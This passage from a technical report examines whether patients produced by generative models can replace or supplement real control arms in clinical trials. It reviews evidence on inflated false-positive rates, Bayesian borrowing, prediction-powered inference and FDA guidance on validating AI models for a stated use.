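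Multiplying the standard error of the generated average by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of generated patients and n is the number of real patients in the training set, restores the missing variance. Statisticians proposed this correction in 2016, and Decruyenaere and colleagues derived it formally. In the example, it multiplies the standard error by 3.3, so the 1,000 generated patients carry as much information as 91 real ones, fewer than the 100 in the training set. In general, m generated patients carry as much information as mn/(m + n) real patients, which is always fewer than n. The corrected test again has a 5% false-positive rate, but its power to detect the 3-point effect is 64%, compared with 80% for a trial with 175 real controls.

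El Emam and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on three real health datasets. Generating more records than the real data contained inflated statistical power. Once they corrected the analysis, the extra records brought only a marginal benefit.

### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of training patients, as it does with ordinary statistical models. Decruyenaere and colleagues tested whether this holds for neural networks. They simulated patients with five variables (age, disease stage, a biomarker, treatment and death), so they knew the true values, and drew datasets of between 50 and 5,000 patients. They trained several generators on each dataset and had each one produce an artificial dataset of the same size. They repeated this 200 times for every size.

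The correction brought the type I error rate in a test of average age back to about 5% for generators based on conventional statistical models, but the rate stayed too high for CTGAN and TVAE. With 5,000 training patients, the average age in CTGAN's records was within 1% of the true value, but the ordinary standard error was 79% too small. The estimates therefore varied almost five times as much as the formula implied, so a 5% test would give false positives about two thirds of the time even with no bias. With 50 training patients, the standard error was 46% too small, so the problem grew with the amount of training data.

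CTGAN's records also understated the effect of age on death, which was 98% too small at 5,000 patients. The researchers had tuned the model on a fidelity score that compares one variable at a time and averages the results, so the score could stay good even when the relationship between variables was lost. A control arm depends on such relationships whenever the statistician adjusts for baseline data.

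In a second test, Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 US census records as the whole population and took samples of 5,000. CTGAN's 95% intervals for the average age contained the true value 12% of the time before the correction and 13% after. Intervals from sequential generation with conventional methods contained it 84% of the time before the correction and 95% after.

The problem arises because developers tune a deep-learning model to balance error and flexibility for a general criterion, such as overall resemblance. That balance can be wrong for any particular quantity, including the average outcome a trial needs. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) also reports that the problem is much more severe for deep generative models than for conventional ones. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test newer generators, such as diffusion models and large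 language models, but expected them to have the same problem.

### Completing the control arms of two stroke trials

Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs*, tested generated controls on two completed trials. The International Stroke Trial (IST) studied aspirin and heparin in 19,435 patients, and IST-3 studied a clot-dissolving drug in 3,035. The outcome was death or dependency on others, and neither trial had found a significant effect on it. In IST, the rate was 1.2 percentage points lower on treatment (95% interval ±1.4 points).

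The researchers treated each trial as if it had stopped recruiting controls early. They trained CTGAN and TVAE on the controls recruited up to that point, generated the missing ones and compared the completed control arm with the real treated patients. To reduce random variation, they averaged the results of 999 trials completed in this way for each model.

With the first 1,000 IST controls, CTGAN changed the estimated effect from a 1.2-point benefit to a 0.4-point harm. With the first 5,000, about half the arm, CTGAN gave a statistically significant benefit of 2.0 points, and TVAE gave a statistically significant benefit of 2.8. Fernandes and colleagues write that every trial completed from the halfway point showed a significant effect, but in their results table this is true only of IST.

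They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 random selections of controls for each model and sample size. They counted a run as incompatible if its interval did not overlap the original trial's.

| Trial and model | Real controls in the arm | Runs with a significant effect | Incompatible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST, CTGAN | 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| IST, CTGAN | 5,000 | 42% | 0% |
| IST, TVAE | 1,000 | 64% | 22% |
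| IST, TVAE | 5,000 | 56% | 2% |
| IST-3, CTGAN | 380 | 22% | 0.3% |
| IST-3, CTGAN | 760 | 5% | 0% |
| IST-3, TVAE | 380 | 45% | 3% |
| IST-3, TVAE | 760 | 9% | 0% |

Most of this error probably comes from the selection of training patients. The outcome rate of 1,000 patients drawn at random from IST's control arm typically differs from the whole arm's rate by about 1.5 percentage points. CTGAN's typical error was 1.8 points and TVAE's was 2.2. Even a generator that exactly reproduced its training patients' outcome rate would therefore have produced a significant effect in about half of the runs, close to CTGAN's 54%. Fernandes and colleagues also found that the effect in each completed trial was correlated with the effect in its training set.

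IST was also an unusually sensitive test. Its original interval barely included zero, so a small shift in the control arm was enough to make the result significant. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that trials are generally only as large as they need to be, so many are near the same boundary.

### Survival times and the choice among 200 generated arms

Cancer trials usually measure the time until death or relapse. Such data are harder to generate because some patients' records show only that the event had not happened when the trial ended. *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a VAE that generates baseline data and survival times together, and compares it with two existing generators, one based on a GAN and one on a VAE.

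The researchers simulated trials of 300 treated and 300 control patients and trained the generators on 100, 200 or all 300 of the controls. For each simulated trial, every generator produced 200 control arms of 300 patients. They compared each generated arm with the treated patients using a log-rank test, the standard test for a difference between survival curves. They ran 100 simulated trials per setting, including settings where the drug had no effect.

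The new model's records resembled the real ones most closely. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.006 to 0.010 in the main simulations, while the two competitors scored 0.012 to 0.041. The type I error rate was still too high for every generator, including the new one.

As a remedy, Chassat and colleagues then kept only one arm from each set of 200 generated arms, the one whose survival curve was closest to that of the training controls, as judged by the highest p-value in a log-rank test. This improved the false-positive rate for their own model, but the rate was still too high when the generated arm was larger than the training set, and it rose as the difference in size grew.

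Simple arithmetic predicts this pattern. Choosing the closest arm removes the random variation among generated arms, but the chosen arm still reproduces any chance error in the training controls. The table gives the expected false-positive rates for an average outcome, with 300 treated patients, 300 patients from an otherwise perfect generator, and no correction.

| Training controls | Any generated arm | Arm closest to the training controls |
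|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11% | 5% |
| 200 | 14% | 8% |
| 100 | 22% | 17% |

With selection, the new model trained on only 100 real controls achieved about the power that 300 real controls would give. Chassat and colleagues interpret this as a real benefit of adding generated patients. However, the test produced too many false positives, and a test that rejects too readily also detects real effects more often, which may explain some or all of the extra power. The gain also shrank or vanished when the time at which patients left the trial depended on their characteristics, which is common in practice.

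The timing of observations can cause errors in psychiatry too. In *Psych-ECA* (2026), a benchmark for psychiatric control arms, conventional model-based controls raised the type I error rate when the timing of patients' visits carried information about their condition, for example because people see a clinician more often while they are unwell.

A sponsor could also abuse the choice among generated arms. The averages of 200 generated arms of 175 patients would vary by about 0.76 points around the model's own average, and the worst of them would typically be about 2.1 points below it. In the example trial, a difference of about 2.1 points counts as a benefit, so a sponsor that picked the worst arm would find a benefit for a useless drug about half the time. Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026), in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, favour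 generated controls but warn of this kind of cherry-picking. They propose that independent third parties generate the patients and withhold them from the sponsor until it has finished collecting data on the treated arm.

### The evidence for rescuing unfinished trials

Many trials stop early because they can't recruit enough patients. In *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated patients could make up the shortfall. They took nine completed breast cancer trials of 50 to 7,576 patients and removed the last 10% to 50% of recruits from both arms. They trained four kinds of generator on the remaining patients and produced replacements. They did this ten times for each trial and pooled the ten analyses with rules that widen the confidence interval to reflect differences between them.

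Sequential trees performed best. When patients generated by this method replaced up to 40% of the real patients, 88–100% of the analyses reached the same conclusion as the published ones, meaning an effect in the same direction with the same statistical significance. Every estimate fell within the original 95% interval, and the new and original intervals overlapped by 80–92% on average. El Kababji and colleagues concluded that a trial with as few as 60% of its planned patients could use this method instead of drawing conclusions from too little data.

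The method relies on early and late patients responding to the treatment in the same way. The researchers tested whether the treatment effect drifted with the order of recruitment and found no sign of it in any of the seven analyses where they could check. But the method can give misleading results even without drift. In the stroke trials, it also did so when the training patients were chosen at random, which rules out any drift.

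The agreement scores are also less impressive than they look, because analysing only the real patients who remained would have scored nearly as well. The researchers tested this by removing patients without replacing them. With 20% missing, eight of the nine analyses that tested a hypothesis still reached the published conclusion, and with half missing, seven did. Every estimate was still within the original interval, and the intervals overlapped by an average of 90% and 81% respectively.

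The overlap between the datasets explains much of this. El Kababji and colleagues expected an estimate to fall within the original interval 83% of the time, which is the right benchmark for an independent repetition of a trial. But their augmented trials shared at least half of their real patients with the original. An estimate from a random 60% of a trial's patients, with no generated patients added, would fall within the full trial's interval about 98% of the time.

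Only one of the trials, a study of the drug olanzapine in 218 patients, had a significant result to reproduce. For the others, agreement mostly meant again finding no significant effect. In the olanzapine trial, sequential trees kept the result significant with up to 40% of the patients replaced. Using copies of real patients as the replacements kept it significant up to 30%. Copies add no new information, so a result that stays significant does not show that the generated patients added any.

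Analysing a partly generated trial as if it were complete also raises the risk of false positives. If a perfect generator replaced 40% of the patients in both arms and nobody corrected the analysis, the false-positive rate would be about 13%. The pooling rules may not remove much of this increase, because all ten versions came from one model trained on the same patients. Differences between them therefore do not reflect how the model would have changed with a different group of early patients. Nine trials are too few to tell a false-positive rate of 13% from one of 5%.

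Other favourable evidence comes from leukaemia research. Eckardt and colleagues report that they replaced the control arm of SORAML, a phase 2 trial of the drug sorafenib, with generated patients and reproduced the original outcome. This shows that the approach can work in one trial, but estimating how often it would fail requires many repetitions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked different questions, and the more favourable results came from less demanding ones.

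| Study | What the model generated | Standard of comparison | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decruyenaere and colleagues | The whole dataset | Known true values | False positives and interval coverage |
| Chassat and colleagues | The whole control arm | Known true effect, in simulations | False positives and power |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 50–90% of the control arm | Result of the full trial | Significant and incompatible results |
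| El Kababji and colleagues | 10–50% of both arms | Published result of the full trial | Agreement with that result |

A comparison with a finished trial is weaker than a simulation because nobody knows the drug's true effect, and the full trial's result is itself subject to chance. This limits both the unfavourable stroke study and the favourable cancer study. Some of the significant effects that Fernandes et al. counted as errors could be real, since IST's interval did not rule out a small benefit. Only Decruyenaere et al. and Chassat et al. could measure a type I error rate, and both found it too high for deep generative models.

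It also matters whether generated patients are in both arms or only the control arm. If a generator makes all outcomes 1 point too low in both arms, the error cancels in the comparison, but it does not cancel if the generator supplies only controls. El Kababji and colleagues replaced patients in both arms, so such an error would have cancelled in their study, but it would have directly affected Fernandes and colleagues' trials. El Kababji and colleagues suggest that future work could add generated patients to the control arm alone, but their results do not show that this would work.

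The type of generator also explains part of the difference. Sequential trees did better than neural networks both in the cancer trials and in El Emam and colleagues' simulations, and the stroke study tested only CTGAN and TVAE, which are neural networks. A better generator would bring the results closer to those of a perfect copy, but even a perfect copy would reproduce the chance errors in its training data.

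Kulynych and colleagues, who discuss the cancer study, define augmentation as successful if the estimated effect has a smaller expected error than it would with the real data alone. A developer who adds artificial records to train an image classifier can test the classifier on new images, but a trial's sponsor has no equivalent test, because measuring the error requires the true effect, which the trial is run to estimate. Although El Kababji and colleagues could compare their results with finished trials, the sponsor of a trial that failed to recruit would have no complete results to compare with. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that ordinary statistical tests on such data are not guaranteed to be valid, and that sponsors need special methods that account for the error in the artificial data.

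A generator can add information only if it is trained on patients outside the trial. Fernandes and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained solely on the trial's own controls, and El Kababji and colleagues propose testing generators trained on earlier trials. The earlier patients would then need to be exchangeable with the sponsor's own, as with an external control arm. A sponsor that already holds their records could analyse them directly and avoid the extra noise and bias of generation. The main reason to generate patients from outside data is that privacy rules prevent the owner from sharing the records. That reason is weaker if the generated records are not private enough. In the records that Chassat and colleagues generated, the smallest group of look-alike patients had about 4 to 6 members, compared with the 11 that the EMA recommends for publishing trial data.

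El Kababji and colleagues also mention a more modest use. A sponsor whose recruitment has stalled could use the augmented analysis to decide whether to pay for more sites or stop the trial. A wrong forecast might still lead the sponsor to abandon a useful drug or expose more patients to a useless one. But if the trial continued, newly recruited patients would provide the evidence on the drug.

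## Error rates when outside evidence enters the analysis

An ordinary test produces too many false positives when a sponsor analyses generated patients as if they were real controls. Statisticians have developed methods that discount or correct outside data. Some keep the false-positive rate at its usual limit, while others allow a higher rate by design. To judge them, a regulator has to decide how much error it will tolerate and whether to measure that error in the worst case or on average.

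### The standard for approval

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA long interpreted this as generally requiring at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. Under the conventional test, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 (2.5%) chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in both of two independent trials (0.025² = 0.000625). Both figures appear in Makary (2026), a journal article in which the FDA's leaders defended making one trial the default and argued that developers can now also establish credibility by working out precisely how a drug acts. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency may still sometimes ask for two trials.

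The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance from June, makes the same shift. It drops the sentence about generally requiring two trials, as AMR.Solutions' comparison, *FDA Jun 2026 draft rev. 1 vs. Dec 2019 draft* (2026), shows. Under the draft, a sponsor can plan on one sound trial plus strong confirmatory evidence, which would usually come from well-controlled trials in a related disease or of a related drug. Without such evidence, the single trial has to be highly persuasive, and early-phase data may then be enough to confirm it. The FDA took comments on the draft until September 22, 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026).

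The FDA describes the one-sided 2.5% significance level as common but not fixed. It may expect a stricter level when there was little reason to think the drug would work, and may accept a looser one for a severe or rare disease without good treatments. The stricter level makes sense because the share of positive results that are false depends on how many of the tested drugs work, as well as on the false-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 drugs each enter one trial with 80% power, and 100 of them work. On average, 80 effective drugs and 22.5 ineffective ones succeed, so 22% of the successes are false. If half of the drugs work, the share is 3%. Requiring success in two such trials lowers the 22% to about 0.9%.

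Two trials give this protection only if their errors are independent. If a model's control patients do 1 point worse than real ones in the example trial, a useless drug passes about 15% of the time. Two trials that share this bias both succeed for a useless drug about 230 times in 10,000, almost as often as one sound trial does. The FDA notes in its draft that identical trials can share a flaw that neither reveals, and it considers two trials of different design potentially more persuasive. It also wants any data on the disease's natural course that a sponsor uses as confirmatory evidence to be distinct from the data that supplied the trial's controls.

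### Power priors and mixture priors

Most proposals for borrowing use Bayesian statistics. The analyst builds the outside data into a prior distribution, which expresses what is known about a quantity before the trial, and then updates it with the trial's data to obtain a posterior distribution.

A power prior gives every outside patient the same discount. It raises the likelihood of the outside data, a measure of how well each possible control average explains them, to a power δ between 0 and 1. If the outcome is continuous and the prior contains nothing else, the estimated control average is

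(n_c Ȳ_c + δ n₀ Ȳ₀) / (n_c + δ n₀),

where n_c and Ȳ_c are the number and average outcome of the trial's own controls, and n₀ and Ȳ₀ are those of the outside controls. With δ = 0 the analyst ignores the outside patients, and with δ = 1 they count in full. Suppose the example trial has 175 patients on the drug and 100 randomised controls, and the sponsor adds 150 outside controls at δ = 0.5. They count as 75 patients, so if they do 1 point worse than the trial's controls would, the drug's estimated effect rises by 0.43 points, just as it would with 75 generated records.

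A fixed δ discounts the outside data by the same amount however badly they fit the trial, whereas a mixture prior adapts to the fit. It combines an informative component, based on the outside data, with a vague component that contains almost no information, and the analyst chooses a starting weight for each. Data from the trial's own controls then shift weight towards the component that predicted them better. In the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, the starting weight on the informative component can represent the probability that the data source is applicable.

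In the same example, suppose the informative component carries as much information as 75 patients, the vague one as much as a single patient, and each starts with a weight of 50%. If the trial's controls match the outside ones exactly, the informative component's weight rises to 87%. It is still 84% if they differ by 1 point, and 50% if they differ by 3 points, which is as large as the drug's effect. It falls to 3% at around 5 points. The mixture protects the trial from a grossly unsuitable comparison group, but it barely discounts a moderate error.

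### Why borrowing cannot raise power under strict control

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that borrowing outside data cannot raise a trial's power if the type I error rate must stay within its limit in every possible case. This also holds for adaptive methods, although some people expect them to gain power when the outside data fit and to guard against error when they don't.

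For many standard problems, a method that borrows outside data cannot have more power than the best test that uses only the trial's data, unless it exceeds the type I error limit. The outside data are already fixed when the trial's results are analyzed, so any borrowing method is a rule that turns the trial's own data into a decision. In these problems, statisticians know the uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power of all rules that respect the limit, whatever the size of the true effect. A borrowing method that respects the limit is one of those rules.

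The theorem requires that the analysis treat the outside data as fixed, that the error limit hold whatever the true control outcome is, and that a most powerful test exist. Such a test exists for a one-sided test of a single response rate and for a one-sided comparison of two normal averages with known, equal variance. For most two-sided tests, the result holds among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to reject the null hypothesis when it is false as when it is true.

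The paper's example is a trial of 40 children with no control arm. A response rate of 20% would be too low to be of interest, and the trial may wrongly declare success at most 5% of the time. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. All the methods below except test-then-pool declare success when there is a posterior probability above 95% that the response rate exceeds 20%. Test-then-pool merges the data from children and adults unless a first test finds that the two groups differ. The power figures assume that 35% of children truly respond.

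| Use of the adult data | Responders needed | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 69% |
| Power prior with δ = 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 79% |
| Power prior with δ estimated from the data, mixture prior with equal weights, or test-then-pool | 11 | 16% | 88% |

Every gain in power comes with a higher error rate. A sponsor could get the same 79% power by ignoring the adults and declaring success at 12 or more responders. If the analyst raises the required posterior probability until the error rate is back under 5%, each Bayesian method again needs 13 responders and is identical to the ordinary test. To study a method that reacts very sharply to agreement, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues constructed one that borrows only when the two response rates are identical. With its error rate under control, it declared success at 12 responders, failure at 13, 14 and 15, and success again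 from 16.

### Averaging the error over plausible truths

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the benefit of borrowing outside data has to give up strict type I error control, but they do not conclude that sponsors should stop borrowing. The Bayesian argument for giving it up is that strict type I error control has to hold for every possible control outcome, including those that nobody considers plausible. If the outside data are a good guide to the true control outcome, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely.

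In the example with 150 outside controls at half weight, the estimated effect counts as a benefit when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error of 1.07 points.

| Outside controls compared with the true control average | False finding of benefit | Power for a 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing, 100 real controls only | 2.5% | 67% |
| 1 point better | 0.4% | 69% |
| Equal | 1.4% | 83% |
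| 1 point worse | 3.9% | 92% |
| 2 points worse | 9.6% | 97% |
| Averaged over the differences the prior expects | 2.5% | 80% |

The prior in this analysis treats a difference of about 1.2 points as typical. Averaged over differences of that size, the false-positive rate is exactly the conventional 2.5%, and power is 13 percentage points higher than without borrowing. This is a strong argument for borrowing if the prior is right, but if real differences are typically twice as large, the average false-positive rate is 6.3%. The analysis therefore relies on the prior to support the exchangeability assumption, and 100 real controls are too few to test that assumption well.

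A regulator could also take a middle position and require the 2.5% limit to hold only for differences of up to 1 point. In the example, the sponsor would then need an estimate above 2.29 points. Power would be 77% if the outside controls match the true average, but 62%, lower than without borrowing, if they do 1 point better. Chance alone can push the difference past 1 point, since the average of 150 patients has a standard error of 0.8 points.

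The FDA accepts in its January draft that the usual 2.5% criterion may be unsuitable when a trial borrows. It still cited the document as a draft in June. A sponsor can define success as a high posterior probability that the effect exceeds a threshold, written Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the effect, a the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c the required probability. The FDA describes three ways to choose these values:

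- The sponsor can set them so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. This suits trials that use Bayesian methods to run an adaptive design, or whose prior contains little information.
- The sponsor can read the posterior probability directly. If it is 98%, the chance that the drug is ineffective is 2%, and the agency judges whether that is small enough. The FDA calls it critical here that the prior reflect the outside data accurately and completely.
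- The sponsor can weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

If the FDA agrees that a trial need not control the type I error rate, the sponsor reports other measures, such as Bayesian power (the probability of success averaged over a prior) and the probability of a correct decision (the share of declared successes in which the drug works). The sponsor should also simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including cases where the drug has no effect, and calculate these measures under both pessimistic and optimistic assumptions.

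Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who has long argued for Bayesian trials, welcomed the FDA's draft Bayesian guidance. His *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has put forward purely Bayesian measures of a design's performance for the first time. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) cites Harrell's objection that the alternative, calibrating Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates, creates confusion. But a sponsor that does not calibrate still needs an agreed threshold, and *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) calls choosing one the framework's fundamental challenge.

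The FDA requires sponsors who want to borrow outside data to explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible, review all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable studies, and fix the method in advance. In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, agency statistician James Travis says that information meant to support approval should ideally match phase 3 data in quality. The leading example in the FDA's draft guidance is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection approved in 2022, whose phase 3 trial borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. That is easier to defend than borrowing control patients alone, because a difference between two randomised arms depends less on who enrolled than a single arm's average does. The FDA lists earlier trials, real-world data and expert opinion among the possible sources for a prior, but not artificial patient records.

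European regulators have written less on the question. In 2019 Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found the EMA open to Bayesian methods but without explicit guidance on inflated type I error. At the agency's workshop on Bayesian statistics in June 2025, Kopp-Schneider (2025) gave an invited talk on the error rates of borrowing, *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*. Two months later, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) explored in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* how a sponsor might justify a higher error rate when a trial borrows external controls, on the premise that sponsors should openly defend the amount of inflation they choose.

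### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's forecasts without any assumption that they are right. The analyst averages the forecasts over a large group of patients, measures the model's average error on real controls, and adds that error back:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ m(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − m(Xⱼ)).

Here μ̂ is the estimated control average and m(X) is the forecast for a patient with baseline data X. The first sum runs over N patients for whom only baseline data are needed, such as those in the treated arm. The second runs over the n real controls, whose outcomes Y are known.

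If the forecasts are 1 point too low for everyone, the first term is also 1 point too low. The real controls then score 1 point above their forecasts, which raises the second term by 1 point and cancels the error. Errors cancel on average for any model, because the expected value of the first term is E[m(X)] and that of the second is E[Y(0)] − E[m(X)], which sum to the true control average, E[Y(0)].

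This argument holds only if both groups come from the same population, which randomisation guarantees within a trial. The sponsor must also finalise the model before seeing the controls' outcomes, as with a prognostic score.

The confidence interval is valid because it includes the uncertainty of the correction. The estimate has the variance

Var(m)/N + Var(Y − m)/n,

and both parts can be calculated from the data. As N grows, the first part disappears but the second does not. For a well-calibrated model whose forecasts correlate R with the outcome, the second part is σ²(1 − R²)/n.

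With 50 real controls and a standard deviation of 10 points, the ordinary 95% interval for the control average is ±2.77 points. Forecasts that correlate with outcomes at R = 0.5 narrow it to ±2.40 if their number is unlimited, a reduction of 13%, since √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87. With forecasts for only the 175 treated patients, the interval is ±2.51. At this correlation, forecasts can give the 50 controls the precision of at most 67. Halving the interval would take a correlation of 0.87, even with unlimited forecasts. Without real controls, the estimate can't be corrected for the model's errors.

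Weak forecasts can widen the interval, because Y − m may vary more than Y. The usual remedy is to multiply each forecast by a factor λ, estimated from the data, which is close to zero for a useless model. If the N patients are the treated arm, subtracting the corrected control average from the treated average gives

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − λ(M̄₁ − M̄₀).

This is the ANCOVA estimate with λ in place of the slope, so the gain in a randomised trial follows the 1 − R² rule. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* (Poulet et al., 2025) applies the method to two-arm trials. In its re-analysis of an Alzheimer's trial, the forecasts fitted controls far better than treated patients. Such forecasts can narrow the interval for the control average by up to 22%, but they barely reduce the noise in the treated average, so the interval for the drug's effect narrows much less.

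This gain is consistent with the borrowing theorem because a test that uses only outcomes is no longer the most powerful one once the trial has recorded baseline data that predict them. Data from the historical patients help to choose a good covariate, but all the evidence on the drug's effect still comes from the trial's own randomised patients. Using the method with forecasts for patients outside the trial would bring back part of the exchangeability problem, because the average forecast would then describe different people.

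### Conformal bands

Conformal prediction puts a band around each forecast that contains the true outcome at least as often as stated, whatever model made the forecast. The analyst sets aside some real control patients, for example 99, and records how far the model's forecast missed each patient's outcome. The 90th smallest miss becomes the half-width of the band. If a new patient comes from the same population, that patient's miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 misses, so the band contains the outcome at least 90% of the time. If the new patients differ in their measured characteristics, the analyst can weight the misses to compensate.

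The guarantee covers individual patients, but a trial depends on the average of an arm. If every forecast is 1 point too low, a slightly wider band will still contain 90% of outcomes, but the control average will also be 1 point too low.

*Psych-ECA* tests how much conformal bands help a trial's decision. Two researchers at Sapien Labs simulated patients with depression, anxiety or psychosis, so they knew how each treated patient would have fared without treatment. Each run had 1,500 outside patients and 300 trial patients. In some settings, the outside patients saw a clinician more often when they were sicker. The table gives the share of runs in which a useless drug appeared to have an effect; the intended rate was 5%.

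| Source of the control outcome | Visits unrelated to illness | Moderate link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own baseline score | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Matched outside patients | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| Linear mixed model | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| Trajectory model, uncalibrated | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| Trajectory model with conformal bands | 50% | 17% | 0% |

The two conventional models failed about half the time in every setting. Conformal bands helped where visits depended on illness, because they widened as the outside data became less reliable, but they did not help where visits were unrelated to illness. The 17% failure rate is still more than three times the intended rate. Each figure comes from only 24 runs. A result of 4 failures in 24 runs (17%) is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 37%, and 0 in 24 with a true rate as high as 14%.

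The paper presents its calibrated model as the best compromise and attributes the low error rate of matching to noise that makes it less accurate. The paper's accuracy results do not support this. Matching had nearly the same error per patient as the calibrated model in depression (2.34 points against 2.31) and a smaller bias in the estimated treatment effect in all three conditions. The paper does acknowledge that reaching the intended error rate would require the analysis to account for the error that all forecasts from one model share.

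### Tipping-point analysis

An analyst can use a tipping-point analysis to calculate how large a bias would have to be to overturn the result, instead of trying to remove the bias. The analyst shifts the outside controls' outcomes by an assumed amount, repeats the test, and increases the shift until the result is no longer significant. Whether the result is convincing then depends on whether a bias of that size is plausible.

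Suppose the example drug shows a benefit of 4 points against 175 outside controls, with a standard error of 1.07. The lower end of the 95% interval is 1.9 points, so a bias of 1.9 points in the drug's favour would make the result non-significant, and a bias of 4 points would explain the whole benefit. If the outside controls supply only 75 of the 175 patients' worth of control information, the same result stays significant until their bias reaches 4.4 points.

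The method can also test a prior. In the trial of 40 children, 12 responders count as a failure without the adult data, but as a success with a mixture prior that gives the adult data a starting weight of 50%. By calculation from the paper's figures, the result changes from failure to success at a starting weight of about 6%. With 12 responders, the result would therefore depend much more on whether the sponsor borrows the adult data than on how much weight the data get.

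A tipping point is more useful when there is something to compare it with. The main four-year result for uniQure's Huntington's therapy AMT-130 was no longer statistically significant after the company updated its external controls, so the bias needed to overturn it was no larger than the difference between two versions of the company's own comparison group. The FDA's June draft includes a similar, qualitative test. One of the conditions it lists under which an externally controlled trial can support effectiveness is an estimated effect so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

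A sponsor can build this allowance into the trial's size, but the number of patients needed rises quickly. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and outside controls are unlimited, so that only the treated patients add noise. With no allowance for bias, a trial needs 87 treated patients for 80% power. If the result has to hold up despite a 1-point bias, it needs 196, and for a 2-point bias it needs 784, more than twice the 350 patients in the randomised trial. The number of patients saved therefore depends on how small the sponsor can credibly show the bias to be, which takes evidence of how far the model's forecasts have differed from actual outcomes in comparable control arms.

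## Validation for a stated use: what the agencies ask of a model

A model's record of predicting past control arms matters much more if the next trial will have no control patients than if the forecasts only make a randomised comparison more precise. The FDA applies this reasoning to AI models throughout drug development. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), covers any model whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and tools that only save a company work, such as software for drafting a submission.

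The agency defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, and the sponsor establishes that trust by collecting evidence. Credibility therefore applies only to that use, so a sponsor that has shown a model works as a covariate must make a separate case for using it to replace a control arm.

### The seven steps and model risk

The FDA proposes that sponsors proceed in this order:

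1. Define the question of interest, meaning the specific question that the model helps to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will predict, how the sponsor will use the output, and what other evidence bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
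7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA wants sponsors to rate decision consequence without regard to how they use the model.

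The draft illustrates the ratings with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in the earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after dosing. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The decision would depend only on the model, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction at home, so the consequence is also high. With both ratings high, the model risk is high.

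In the other case, a manufacturer uses a model to check images of every vial for the right fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This independent check lowers the model's influence and brings the model risk down to medium.

The rating determines how much evidence the FDA expects. The agency may request very little for some low-risk models, and everything on its list and more for a high-risk model. It strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating and the plan with it before they start. Sponsors with unusual trial designs can have this discussion through the FDA's Complex Innovative Trial Design programme.

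The ideas behind steps 1 to 3 come from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based computer simulations of medical devices. A simulation of a heart valve solves equations that also hold for valves nobody has made yet, and an engineer can check the result by testing a real valve on a bench. A model of control patients has learned patterns from earlier patients, and no equation ensures that those patterns will hold for the next ones. The closest equivalent to a bench test is a comparison with real control patients, whom the trial no longer has when the sponsor replaces the control arm with the model.

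### One forecasting model in two contexts of use

The same steps apply to the example trial, although neither of the draft's cases involves control patients. Suppose a sponsor has a model that forecasts patients' clinical scores after a year on the control treatment, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcomes. The sponsor could randomise 350 patients and use the forecasts as a covariate, or it could give everyone the drug and use the forecasts as the entire control arm.

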